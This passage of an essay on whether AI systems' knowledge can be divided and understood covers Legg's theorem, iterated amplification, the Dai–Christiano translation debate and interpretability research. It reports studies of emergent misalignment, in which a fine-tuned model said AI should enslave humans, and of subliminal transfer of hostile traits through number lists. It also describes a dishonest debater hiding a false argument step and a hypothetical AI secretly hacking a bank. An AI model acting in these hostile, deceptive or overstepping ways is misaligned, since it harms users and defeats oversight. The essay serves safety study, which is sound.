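The reply still holds, because an engineer who wants to build a system does have the text. But the reply's claim about size needs to be narrower. People can write a short procedure that turns an enormous record of the world into a capable system, but they haven't found a short description of what the system knows. The argument that this knowledge is irreducibly large is compatible with people being able to train such a system.

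### Legg's theorem

A mathematical result seems to count against even the narrower claim. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, which first appeared in 2006, Legg (2018) asks how simple a very general learner could be. His learner is a program that reads a sequence of zeros and ones and guesses each symbol before seeing it. It has learned a sequence if, from some point on, it never guesses wrong. Legg allows it unlimited time, memory and data.

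A very simple program can learn some very complex sequences. Suppose a string of a million random bits repeats forever. A short program that looks for repetition will eventually predict the sequence perfectly, even though describing the sequence takes about a million bits. Like Turing's notebook, the program starts with a short procedure and gets the rest of its content by observation.

But for every predictor there is also an infinite sequence in which it gets every symbol wrong. Each symbol in that sequence is the opposite of what the predictor guesses after seeing all the earlier ones. For example, if the predictor starts by guessing 0 and afterwards always guesses that the last symbol will repeat, the sequence is 101010…, a pattern simple enough for a child to continue.

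A program that generates this contrary sequence needs only a copy of the predictor and a few instructions for reversing its guesses. So if p is the predictor and s the sequence,

K(s) ≤ K(p) + c.

Now suppose that p can learn every sequence with a description length of up to n bits. It can't learn s, so s must have a description length greater than n. Putting the two together gives

n < K(s) ≤ K(p) + c, and therefore K(p) > n − c.

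A learner that handles every sequence up to a million bits must be about a million bits long. Legg shows that a learner only slightly longer than that is enough, so the limit is close to exact. Letting the learner give probabilities doesn't help, because a contrary sequence can always continue with whichever symbol the learner assigned the lower probability.

The theorem is about the learner before it has seen any data, so it applies to the training procedure itself. To build a system that could learn anything up to a high level of complexity, people would have to write a very long program.

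They don't need one, because the world isn't arranged to contradict them. The contrary sequence exists only because something runs the predictor and reverses each answer, and rivers and grammars don't do that. Legg's own results support this answer. He describes one small program that learns every sequence whose nth symbol takes fewer than 2^n steps to compute, which covers almost anything people could hope to calculate. After seeing n symbols, it runs every program up to n bits long for 2^(n+1) steps each, and predicts using the first one that fits those symbols.

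Nobody could use it, because predicting the 101st symbol would take up to about 6 × 10^60 steps. The theorem applies again to learners that have to finish in a reasonable time, because reversing a quick predictor's guesses is also quick. Every practical learner therefore fails on some sequences that are both simple and fast to compute. People can still write a short, useful training procedure if the regularities in the world happen to suit it, and the success of language models is good evidence that many of them do. Exceptions arise wherever someone studies a system in order to defeat it, as spammers do with spam filters.

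Using an argument like Chaitin's, Legg also proved that above a certain complexity, which he puts at around 1,000 bits, no standard formal system can prove that a particular program learns every sequence up to that complexity. He concluded that people would have to develop very general learners mainly by experiment.

### What the procedure lets people predict

Someone can know a rule without knowing its consequences. Turing said that philosophers and mathematicians are especially prone to the fallacy of thinking that all the consequences of a fact come to mind along with the fact. Someone who has read a training procedure might predict a great deal about the finished system or almost nothing.

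The best support for the reply comes from scaling laws, which are formulas that relate a model's loss to its number of parameters, its amount of data and the computation used in training. According to OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023), the company accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss by fitting a curve to the losses of models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation.

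Such formulas have also changed how engineers build models. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and concluded that the large models of the time had too many parameters for the amount of text they learned from. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens of text. This took about as much computation as training an earlier model, Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and learned from 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, the broad exam, and Gopher scored 60%. Lillicrap and Kording had this sort of intervention in mind when they said that knowing the recipe gives people leverage.

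But researchers made these predictions by training many smaller models, measuring them and extending the trend, not by reading the training code. The loss is also an average over all text, so it doesn't show which abilities a model will have. On one reasoning test in OpenAI's report, models had been getting worse as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend and did very well.

Two results from 2025 show how much a description of the training procedure can leave out about the resulting model. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues took GPT-4o, a finished language model, and trained it further on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for programming help and received code with a security flaw and no warning. On eight selected open-ended questions about other subjects, the retrained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave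 humans. The original model almost never gave such answers.

The researchers repeated the training with the same insecure code but changed the requests, so that the user asked for flawed code to use in a security class. The hostile answers disappeared, so the code alone hadn't caused them. The cause was apparently what the examples implied about whoever was answering. Before publishing, the team asked other researchers to rate how surprising different possible results would be, and they rated this one as very surprising.

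GPT-4o's original training is secret, so outsiders didn't know its whole procedure. But the same thing happened, less often, in the open model Qwen2.5-Coder. Everyone involved could also have known the additional training completely, since the learning rule was standard and a person could read all 6,000 examples in 100 hours, at a minute each. They didn't know what the model already contained or how those examples would change it.

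Cloud, Le and colleagues, in *Subliminal Learning*, found an effect that reading the training examples could not have revealed. They instructed a model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They filtered out everything except numbers, then used 10,000 of these lists to train another copy of the original model without the instruction. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before training and about 60% of the time afterwards.

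Models passed on harmful tendencies in the same way. The researchers took a model with the hostile behaviour that Betley's team had found, had it produce lists of numbers, and removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A model trained on the remaining numbers gave harmful answers nearly 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for models trained on numbers from ordinary sources.

This complicates Drexler's plan, which relies on engineers checking the material they teach from, because no inspector would object to a list of numbers. But the effect mostly vanished when the two models came from different starting models, so engineers could avoid much of the danger by never teaching a system from the output of a model that shares its starting model.

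Cloud and colleagues also explained part of their result by analysing the learning rule. They proved that if two networks start from the same parameters and the first changes slightly, a small step of training the second to imitate the first's outputs can't move the second away from the first, whatever the inputs are. The same parameters produce both the numbers and the remark about owls, so training a network to copy the numbers tends to pass on the remark too. This supports the reply, because the explanation was available from the training procedure all along. But the theorem doesn't specify which traits will pass on or how strongly.

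These two cases show that the gap can concern something as important as whether a system is hostile to its users. They don't show how often training surprises people, because researchers are more likely to publish a surprise than one of the many training runs that went as expected. The procedure is explicit enough that a large enough tree of people could carry it out by hand, each doing a little arithmetic, without any of them learning what knowledge the finished network contained.

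The reply is therefore a good answer to whether people can build a highly capable system on principles they understand, but it does not show that they can understand the system they have built. Turing already doubted that they could in 1950. He expected the teacher of a learning machine to be able to predict its behaviour to some extent while remaining "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside".

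## Dividing a hard problem among people who each see a small part

People who carried out a training procedure by hand would not learn what the finished system knew. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has proposed iterated amplification, which gives people a larger role. They break a hard question into pieces each small enough for one person to handle, then combine their answers, and an AI system learns from the result. This works only if the knowledge needed for the answers divides into pieces of that size. Christiano and his critics have argued in detail over whether it does, often using a translator's skill as their example.

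### How iterated amplification works

Training needs a way to tell good answers from bad ones. A program can check who has won a game of Go, and a person can check whether a photograph shows a cat. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) addresses tasks where neither kind of check works, such as choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. Nobody can take in everything relevant to the choice, and it would take about ten years to see how a design worked out.

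In this method, a person works with an AI model that is still in training. The person gets a question and asks the model a smaller question that would help answer it. After a fixed number of these exchanges, the person writes an answer to the original question. The model then trains on the original question and the person's answer, so it can later answer similar questions without help.

The model answers at random at first, so the person can answer only questions that need no help. Once the model has learned to answer those, the person can use it to answer the simple parts of slightly harder questions, and the model learns to answer the harder questions too. A second model learns to imitate how the person chooses the smaller questions and combines the answers, so the person doesn't have to do this every time.

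In *Capability amplification*, Christiano (writing as paulfchristiano, 2019) describes a system that can't answer whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water, but can supply three relevant facts: people measure solubility by how much of a substance dissolves in a fixed quantity of water, a litre of water dissolves 360 grams of salt, and a litre dissolves 2 kilograms of sugar. A person who asks for these facts separately can work out that sugar is between five and six times as soluble.

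Each round of training in effect adds a level of helpers. If every person asks ten smaller questions, a tree with six levels below the first person contains 1,111,111 people. Nobody has to assemble them, because in each round one person consults a model that has learned to imitate the levels below.

The ideal version of the tree has no size limit. Christiano calls it HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH", and the name contains itself because everyone in the tree can consult people who have trees of their own. Everyone is a copy of the same person, so the lower levels have no specialists. No computer could run HCH, but defining it takes only a description of how one person behaves and a rule for passing questions and answers. In some versions, a message can also point to a long document, so a helper who hasn't read a book can ask others to look something up in it.

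Factored cognition is the general name for this approach. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, by Ought, a non-profit that studies the idea, describes a procedure that can call on workers at most n times, with 15 minutes allowed for each short task. With a limit of 1,000 calls, the procedure could use 250 hours of work.

This division of labour is much stricter than the one at a laptop company, where an engineer can spend years learning one component and can talk to colleagues when something unexpected happens. A helper in the tree starts afresh, and anything the helper learns is lost unless it goes into the answer. Because helpers communicate only through questions and answers, the problem has to be nearly decomposable in Simon's sense, with its parts interacting weakly enough that short messages can describe the interactions.

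The trained network doesn't have to divide in the same way. Christiano and colleagues discard the tree after training and expect that the model will generally not follow the same steps, since treating a problem as a whole is often more efficient. So even if the method worked perfectly, it would produce a network of unlabelled parameters. People would know how the answers in its training came about, but they still couldn't read what the network had learned.

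### Why each helper should see so little

Larger pieces would make the work easier, but Christiano wants to keep them small for safety. Some messages might persuade or manipulate a person into working against the group, and ten copies of that person would all give in to the same message. He hopes that only fairly complicated messages can do this. If so, helpers who see only simple questions are safe, and the group as a whole can still handle complicated ones.

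He estimated how well people could check this. Someone who writes a test question every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, produces about 200,000 a year, and ten people produce 2 million. He thought that with some further effort, researchers could establish whether 100 million random questions included a harmful one. He would feel fairly safe relying on helpers up to that level of complexity, but not if the number of questions were closer to 10^30.

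For the hope to come true, splitting a question has to make it simpler. Christiano suggested measuring the complexity of a question Q as −log μ(Q), where μ(Q) is the probability that someone picking questions at random would pick Q. He supposed that half the time the person would think of a random question and then pick one of the N smaller questions it splits into. The same smaller question can come from many larger ones. For example, "When did this happen?" helps with both "Did this cause the Great Depression?" and "Did the Spanish flu cause this?" So if Q′ is the smaller question and Q₁, Q₂ and so on are all the larger questions that lead to it,

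μ(Q′) ≥ (μ(Q₁) + μ(Q₂) + …) / 2N.

Q′ is therefore at least as simple as each larger question, as long as none of them makes up more than 1/(2N) of the total. If questions split into 16 pieces, that limit is 1/32. A helper who sees one piece must then be unable to narrow the original question down to fewer than 32 equally likely candidates, so the piece must leave out at least five bits of information about it. Christiano was sure that this wasn't the right definition and expected a better one to replace it. But it does show a disadvantage of making his scheme safe, which is that a helper isn't supposed to know what the answer is for.

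*Capability amplification* also describes a deliberately hard case. The tree must write a very good textbook on general relativity, but the person being copied has never learned calculus and each copy works for only one day. It may be impossible to teach that person relativity in a day. The copies would then have to write correct sentences about a theory that no single copy understood, with the understanding spread among them. Christiano said this sounded like a hard problem and did not claim to have solved it.

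Ought's researchers raised a similar difficulty in 2018. A student halfway through a mathematics textbook has picked up habits of thought from solving many easier problems. Helpers with 15 minutes each lack these habits and would have to rely instead on written notes about what each statement means and what follows from it. The researchers weren't sure how to do that. They also noticed that the plan resembled the hand-written AI of earlier decades, which had failed. They thought their plan might succeed because they could allow calculations far too long for anyone to run and then train a network to imitate the results.

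### The translator's skill

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment, proposed translation as an example of a skill that can't be divided among people. A translator who has learned from many English phrases and their French equivalents may have acquired something like a trained network, which translates a sentence when it receives one but can't be consulted in any other way. Ten people who each see two words of a 20-word sentence can't use that skill, even if all ten are expert translators.

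Christiano accepted this. He proposed splitting the sentence further anyway and accepting a worse translation. After enough splitting, the system might have no knowledge of French, and its helpers could suggest little more than looking words up in a dictionary. In effect, he said, this would replace the original person with an "impoverished" one who could respond only to the billion most common questions. But he thought that might be enough if the system as a whole could learn French from dictionaries, books and human experts, and store what it learned outside the helpers' heads.

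Christiano also thought that helpers could recover much of the skill by working through the meaning of a sentence. To test this, Dai chose a subtly ambiguous sentence about undisciplined children in a class, some of whom couldn't sit still for long. Christiano proposed that helpers cut the sentence in two at every possible place, list the likely meanings of each half, and judge which combinations made sense. Other helpers would do the same with each half. To judge a meaning, they could ask whether a phrase was an idiom, what would follow if the sentence were true, or how people had used similar phrases elsewhere.

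The amount of work depends on how much the helpers can share. There are more than 1.7 billion ways to break a 20-word sentence into single words by repeatedly splitting each part in two. But the sentence contains only 210 unbroken stretches of words, so if the helpers save and share their answers, they need to examine each stretch only once. It is harder to choose the right meaning for a stretch, because it may have several, and the right one may depend on words at the other end of the sentence or on an earlier page.

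Dai had two further objections. First, networks can already learn to translate from examples, but he doubted that they could learn to apply linguistics well enough to rebuild the skill step by step. The smaller tasks might therefore be harder to learn than translation itself, and Christiano agreed that his method fails if they are much harder. Second, linguistics may be incomplete. If nobody in the tree has the concept of implicature (what a speaker suggests without saying it), all the helpers will make the same mistakes, and asking more helpers won't correct them.

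The second objection led to the problem of finding faults in the tree. Suppose a customer returns a badly translated sentence. In a neural network, gradient descent works out how much each parameter contributed to the error. In a tree of people, the mistake may lie anywhere in a huge set of questions about what the sentence probably meant. One participant suggested starting from the correct answer and asking at each step which of the smaller answers should have been different. Dai replied that several combinations of changes might each have repaired the result, and that the step that combined the answers might itself be at fault. If nobody can find the faults, the tree's parts are less separable than they look, because separable parts should make faults easier to find.

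The loss might extend beyond translation. Dai argued that people use the same kind of hidden skill to work out what someone wants from a request, so a system built from helpers who lacked it would take requests too literally. If asked to make money, it might secretly hack into a bank without realising that its user would object. Christiano thought a competent system could easily avoid that mistake, and that an honest system could make some mistakes and still let its user correct it.

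Problems that can be divided may not divide equally well. Dai has argued that the method could produce dangerous combinations of abilities by improving some faster than others. Designing a more destructive weapon may break down into technical questions more easily than persuading countries to cooperate does. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that if ordinary people in an HCH tree can together produce something far more intelligent than any of them, the intelligence must come from how they interact. So, he argues, the tree as a whole may be untrustworthy even if every person in it is trustworthy. By the same reasoning, a person could understand every exchange in the tree without understanding what the tree as a whole was doing.

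### Knowledge that waits for its cue

A contributor to an online forum gave a more general reason to doubt that expertise can be divided. The contributor argued that a person's understanding consists of a vast number of small mental routines, nearly all of them idle at any moment, and that each becomes active when a particular situation arises. A programmer can rely on the rule that Python code runs the same way on Windows and Mac computers because other routines become active when there might be an exception. One responds when a program handles the location of a file, and another when it draws a window on the screen.

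The contributor compared this to a team meeting, where someone may say nothing for most of the meeting but object immediately when a colleague suggests an idea that failed last week. Factored cognition is more like a meeting where each person gives a report and leaves, so whoever could have spotted the mistake is no longer there to object.

This is an argument for entanglement, because any piece of knowledge might matter to any part of the problem. Its evidence is mostly introspection, and the contributor was only "cautiously pessimistic". Helpers could also leave fuller reports. Another participant pointed out that an AI system could work on a problem for an hour, write down everything it had found and pass that to the next system. This would count as dividing the problem, though probably not efficiently. But somebody still has to connect the reports, and some exceptions appear only when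 three or more facts combine.

The essay under discussion suggested that a smaller problem is worth splitting off if it has a short solution. A chess player may need a long time to discover that a bishop move is terrible, but can then report it in a few words. A player who spends an hour thinking generally about the same position might have many half-formed ideas about different moves and no short way to pass them on. The length of the report is a rough measure of how narrow the interface is. By this measure, some parts of a problem may separate well and others badly, and people often can't tell which until they have thought about the whole problem for a while.

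### Helpers who carry out a learning procedure

The people in the tree can avoid all these objections if they stop trying to use their own expertise. Ought's researchers pointed out that people who pass each other small tasks can carry out any computation, since each person can perform one step of a program. They could therefore run a program that learns to translate.

Suppose the system has two French phrases with their translations, "la maison" ("the house") and "la fleur" ("the flower"). Seven different pairs of a French word and an English word occur together in these phrases, and each pair has a helper who keeps its score. Every English word in a phrase is worth one point, which the helpers divide between the two French words in the same phrase. In the first round they divide it equally. The helper for "la" and "the" collects half a point from each phrase, or one point in total. The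 helper for "la" and "house" collects half a point, and so does the helper for "la" and "flower". The total for "la" is two points, of which "the" has 50% and "house" and "flower" have 25% each.

In the second round, the helpers divide each point in proportion to these shares. "House" has 25% of the total for "la" but 50% of the total for "maison", so two-thirds of its point now goes to "maison". Less goes to "la", and the share of "the" in the total for "la" rises to 60%, then to 69% after a third round. Over the same two rounds, the share of "house" in the total for "maison" rises from 50% to 57% and then to 64%. The helpers learn which words belong together without needing to know any French.

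So a tree of people could acquire something like the translator's skill even if the skill itself can't be divided. Only the learning procedure has to be divisible, and it is short. This is the same as the reply that people only have to write down the training procedure, except that here people also carry it out in place of the computer. Dai said he knew of no other way for the tree to match the best machine translators, and described each person in it as a "human transistor" or "human neuron".

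### Dai's dilemma

This solution may defeat the purpose of the tree. Seven scores for pairs of words are easy to read, but a system that stores only which words go together translates badly. Good machine translators keep what they have learned in a very large number of weights. If helpers updated those weights by hand, following the same procedure as a computer, they would end up with the same weights, which would be as opaque as those of an ordinary network. Dai asked what advantage this would have over training the network directly.

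The alternative is to let the helpers use what they understand, but then they lose the parts of their skill that can't be broken into pieces. Learning from outside experts leads to the same choice. Large pieces of a task may contain a harmful message that corrupts the expert's answers, while small pieces limit the system to what the expert can express about them. Dai ultimately saw no clear way to safely learn how to be helpful.

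Christiano thought the helpers could do more than act as transistors. People who work on small pieces can still apply common sense to them, so the method can handle more than a hand-written program can. He also thought the tree could define a calculation far too slow to run, and a trained network could then approximate the result. But when Dai asked about skills that have no readable structure, Christiano conceded that he expected the system would sometimes have to use a pattern simply because it made good predictions. For instance, someone who can see only the inputs and outputs of a random electronic circuit with 20 components eventually has to guess and check. He said people would need a separate argument that using such patterns was safe.

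Dai supported the objection with an example from chemistry. A network might learn to predict some property of a molecule from measurements, while a tree of people would have to simulate the molecule's quantum mechanics or discover quantum mechanics for itself. Christiano replied that the tree needed only to find whatever pattern the network was using. Dai then asked why people shouldn't just train a separate network on the measurements and let the tree consult it. Christiano agreed that a final version of the method probably wouldn't look for such patterns in two places.

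Christiano hoped the tree would produce a model of the world that was comprehensible in a limited sense. People would understand how the model had improved, because they would supply the reasoning that made it good, but they wouldn't understand everything in it. He thought amplification might succeed in either of two ways. The tree might rest on a small, explicit core of reasoning that people understood, or on a messy core that it had learned from human behaviour. If the method worked at all, he put the chance of each at about 50%.

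### Learning the prior

In 2020 Christiano described a more direct way to keep the knowledge readable, which he called "learning the prior" and which is also known as imitative generalisation. A prior is what someone believes before seeing the evidence. A network's design and learning rule give it something like a prior, which may lead it from past cases to conclusions about new ones that no sensible person would draw. Christiano wanted to replace this prior with a person's judgement about what is plausible.

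The plan is to look for a text, Z, that would help a person predict the past cases correctly. Let x be a question and y its answer. People read Z and answer some of the questions, and a network f learns to predict what answers they would give. People also judge how plausible Z is in itself. The search then tries to find the text with the highest value of

log Prior(Z) + Σ log f(y | x, Z),

where the sum runs over all the past cases. The first term rewards texts that people find plausible, and the second rewards texts that lead people to the right answers.

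Suppose there are 1,000 past cases, and adding a chapter to the text raises the probability people give to the right answer from 50% to 55% in each one. The second term then goes up by 1,000 × log₂(0.55/0.50), or about 138 bits. The search should therefore accept the chapter unless it makes the text more than 2^138 times less plausible. The search can accept a strange claim if it explains enough of the evidence, but a person can still see the claim in the text.

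For the two French phrases, Z could be a note that "la" means "the", "maison" means "house" and "fleur" means "flower". A helper with this note can translate either phrase, and anyone can correct one entry without changing the others. A text for the whole of French would be very large, because it would have to include grammar, idioms and a huge number of exceptions, but it might still divide into parts a person could understand, as an encyclopaedia does. No helper would have to consider more than one past case at a time.

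This would be a good answer to Dai's dilemma, but the text might have to be enormous. Christiano considered texts of trillions of words. Reading one trillion words at 250 words a minute, without stopping, would take about 7,600 years. He therefore suggested that the network f learn from a tree of people, or from AI systems that argue with each other and quote short passages of Z to support their claims. The text would also be too long to write out, so a second network would produce any part of it on request, for example by summarizing a topic and then expanding the summary step by step.

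To make the search manageable, Christiano proposed looking for a compact list of numbers from which the second network could generate the text. Engineers would then store only those numbers and two trained networks, none of which a person can read. This makes the plan somewhat less appealing, because people would have to trust that the network generates the same text each time and that the predictions depend on that text. Christiano's design addresses the second worry, because f learns only what people would answer after consulting the text, so storing its own facts about the world would not improve its predictions. A reader of the proposal objected that a very long text might still contain patterns that influenced the network without meaning anything to a person.

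Christiano was excited about the idea but said he was nowhere near a convincing argument that it could work. Finding a good text might be much harder than training an ordinary network on the same cases. It also isn't clear that a text can contain every skill. If a translator can't say why one phrase sounds better than another, somebody has to put the difference into words, or the text has to list the cases one by one.

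### Tests on problems that people knew how to split

Christiano and colleagues tested iterated amplification on five artificial tasks. In one, the model received a table that gave, for each of 64 items, the item that came next. It then had to say where someone would end up after starting at a given item and following the table for up to 63 steps. The way to split this is simple. To go 40 steps, ask where the first 20 lead, then ask where another 20 lead from there. If σ^k(x) is the item reached after k steps from x, then

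σ^(2k)(x) = σ^k(σ^k(x)),

with one extra step for odd numbers. Five halvings bring 63 steps down to one, which anyone can look up in the table. The other tasks included finding the shortest path through a network of 64 points and working out the value of a variable from a long list of definitions.

A short program written in advance for each task split the questions, so no people took part. The researchers compared this method with ordinary training, in which the model saw correct answers from the start. With iterated amplification, the model learned all five tasks with at most a modest delay, although training used about twice as much computation for each question. Ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification needed none for the full questions. Amplification used the splitting program between 6,000 times (for the list of definitions) and 24,000 times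 (for the shortest paths).

Errors built up a little from level to level, because an answer was right only if several answers from the level below were right. Accuracy was therefore slightly lower on questions that needed more splitting. The model still learned, but the tasks had at most 64 items and exact answers.

The experiment shows that a network can learn from a division of labour without being given the solution to a whole problem. It can't show that interesting problems divide, because the researchers chose tasks that do and supplied the division themselves. They acknowledged that their results provide no evidence on whether people could split up real tasks. They expected that people could, and gave the transit system as an example. One helper might estimate the building costs, another might look for groups of passengers whom a design served badly, and someone would then weigh the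 answers. They argued that the division doesn't have to be efficient, since the model can learn from a team that does even 10% better than a single copy of it.

The Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle that Meyerson and colleagues split into about a million steps in 2025, is also a problem that people already knew how to divide. A player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. To move a stack of n disks, the player moves all but the largest to the spare peg, moves the largest, and then moves the others on top of it. This takes 2^n − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 for 20 disks. A task this long is a severe test of reliability, since one error in 10,000 steps would mean about 100 errors in a million. But the rule for splitting the puzzle is in many programming textbooks, so even a perfect run would be no evidence that a translator's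 skill can be split.

When nobody knows beforehand how a problem should be divided, someone has to propose a division, and it may be misleading. This can happen in debate, a related method in which AI systems argue for different answers before a human judge and break their arguments into smaller claims. A dishonest system can present an argument of 100 steps that all look sound, although one is false. Its opponent may know that the conclusion is wrong but be unable to find the false step, and a guess has a 1 in 100 chance of being right. The judge can then follow every step and still reach the wrong verdict. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a new form of debate, prover-estimator debate, to address it.

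## What separable parts have been found in trained networks

In Christiano's tests, people decided how to divide each task before training began. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability instead look for parts in a network already trained in the ordinary way, with no instruction to keep anything separate. They look for features, such as a pattern of activity that appears whenever a text mentions a bridge, and for circuits that connect features into a computation. Their main test is ablation, which means removing a part to see what fails. A supposed circuit for closing brackets is a good candidate for a module if removing it stops the network from closing brackets but otherwise leaves its writing unchanged, but not if many other abilities fail too.

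### A network that adds on a circle

The clearest success concerns modular addition, the clock-face arithmetic that Byrnes's opponent mentioned. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a small network does it on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 50 is 37. The network has one layer and is a transformer, the design behind most language models. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. At first it only memorised those sums, but after about 10,000 passes through them it began to get nearly all the others right as well.

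The network places each number on a circle. It turns a number a into the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number, and stores the cosine and sine of that angle. Going up by 113 always leads back to the same point, as it should on this clock. The network then combines the two numbers a and b using identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

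These give the position of the sum on the circle. For each of the 113 possible answers c, the network calculates a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, which happens here only if c is the right answer. But on a single circle the best wrong answer scores 0.998, which is too close to the right answer's score. The network therefore uses five circles, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds up the scores. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than about 2.6, because a wrong answer that is close to the right one on some circles is far from it on others.

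This formula explains 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the five frequencies, the loss rose sharply, but when they removed everything else from the output, it fell by 70%. Of the 512 units in the network's main block, 433 each work almost entirely at one frequency. So most of the block consists of five groups of units that do the same calculation on different circles, and the network adds their results to get the scores.

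The groups come close to being modules by Simon's test, and anyone who knows trigonometry can understand them. A few lines of formulas can replace more than 200,000 parameters with almost no loss of performance.

Modular addition is an unusually favourable case, though. Researchers can check every possible input, each sum has one exact answer, and a single circuit performs the whole computation. Nanda and colleagues still needed a great deal of manual effort. The mathematics the network used was already known, so they only had to recognise it, and *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) points out that this use of it is specific to modular addition. Training also penalised large weights, and without that or some similar pressure the network only memorised its training examples.

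Other networks have since learned the same method. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found it in an image-generating network that does sums with pictures of numbers. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that different training settings can produce different circuits for the same task, so a person who understands one network that adds can't assume that another works the same way in detail.

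### How well units divide into clusters

Researchers have also tried to measure how far networks divide into parts without first working out what the parts do. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) treats a network as a set of points joined by lines, where each point is a unit and each line is as strong as the weight between two units, ignoring its sign. An algorithm then sorts the units into groups so that as little connection strength as possible runs between groups. The score for the result is called the n-cut:

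n-cut = Σ W(Xᵢ, outside Xᵢ) / W(Xᵢ, everything)

Here Xᵢ is one group, the top of the fraction is the total strength of its connections to other groups, and the bottom is the total strength of all its units' connections. The n-cut is essentially Simon's test applied to single units. If four groups each have a tenth of their connection strength leading outside the group, the n-cut is 0.4. Four groups with no connections between them would score 0. An evenly connected network, cut at random into four equal groups, would score about 3, because three-quarters of each group's connections would lead outside it.

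The researchers trained small networks to recognise images, pruned them and sorted their units into four groups. They then compared each network's n-cut with that of 320 versions of the same network with shuffled weights. Every network trained on pictures of clothing had a lower n-cut, meaning more separable groups, than all its shuffled versions. The same was true of two-thirds of the networks trained on handwritten digits, but only one in ten of those trained on colour photographs. The trained networks were still "rather monolithic in an absolute sense". *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) extended the work to well-known image networks that other researchers had trained, and again found that training often made networks more clustered than random ones.

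This suggests that ordinary training makes some networks slightly more separable, but still far from fully separable. The result isn't evidence about whether a person could understand the parts, because the n-cut doesn't depend on what any group of units does.

A poor score also doesn't prove that a network has no modules. *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022) warns that clusters in a diagram of connections are different from parts with separate functions. In the adding network, for example, each of the five groups of units connects to all 113 possible answers, so a measure of connection strength would probably not show the groups as separate, although trigonometry separates them cleanly. *Neural Sculpting* (2023) tested a related measure on networks whose tasks had a known structure, and the measure often failed to detect that structure. In densely connected networks, it gave a score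 of zero for any number of groups.

### Several concepts in the same units

In language models, units are also often the wrong things to group. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains that a single unit often responds to unrelated concepts. A likely reason is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has units by spreading each one over many units.

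Suppose a network has two units, whose activity can be plotted as a point on a sheet of paper. Three features can share these units if their directions on the paper are 120 degrees apart. When only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the measurement along its direction is 1, and the measurement along each of the other two is cos 120°, or −0.5. Units that turn negative numbers into zero will remove the −0.5, leaving the correct values. But if the first two features are both active at strength 1, the measurement along each of their directions is only 0.5, which is too low. Superposition works well as long as the features that share units rarely occur together.

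Features in superposition can therefore be fairly separate even though no unit belongs to only one of them. To find such features, researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the activity of the first. If 1,000 numbers describe the activity at some point in a language model, the autoencoder might convert them into 100,000 numbers, one for each feature and nearly all of them zero, and then rebuild the original 1,000 from the few that aren't. Its training penalises errors in the rebuilt numbers and the use of many features at once. People then look at the texts that activate each feature and try to give it a name, the kind of label that Wentworth said a trained network lacks.

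Many of the features match concepts that people recognise, but they don't account for everything in the activity. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) cites a test on GPT-4 in which researchers replaced the activity of one layer with a reconstruction from an autoencoder with 16 million features. The altered model predicted text about as well as GPT-4 would have with only 10% of its training computation. Models improve fastest early in training, so the loss in performance was less severe than the 10% figure may suggest. But it came from replacing the activity of just one layer, and errors can build up when researchers replace several.

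The list of features also depends on researchers' choices, such as the size of the autoencoder. A larger autoencoder may split one feature into several narrower ones. For example, a feature for dogs might become separate features for each breed. So an autoencoder can make a model's activity easier to read, but it doesn't settle how many parts the model has. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) gives this splitting as one reason why methods based on activity haven't produced a standard way to divide a model into a small set of reusable mechanisms.

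### Following a language model's steps

A list of features doesn't show how they work together, so Ameisen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tried to trace the connections. They built a replacement model by swapping the original units in most of the network for features that people could try to interpret. Each feature responds to the activity at one layer and contributes to the output of that layer and later ones. They trained up to 10 million features for a small 18-layer language model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model.

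The best readable replacement for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original in 50% of cases. The test included only tokens that the original had predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so it left out the easy ones.

To study a single prompt more closely, the researchers added back whatever the features had missed and froze the model's attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier words it draws on. The corrected version gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, though possibly for different reasons. They used it to graph which features affected which. In one example, the model had to complete the abbreviation of an invented organisation, the National Digital Analytics Group, after the letter N. Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each activated features for outputting that word's first letter, and these combined to produce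 "DAG".

To check such graphs, Ameisen and colleagues strengthened or weakened a feature in the original model and compared the changes in other features with the graph's predictions, which were mostly right. This is evidence that the steps are separable on particular prompts, since a researcher could change one step and roughly predict the effect on the next.

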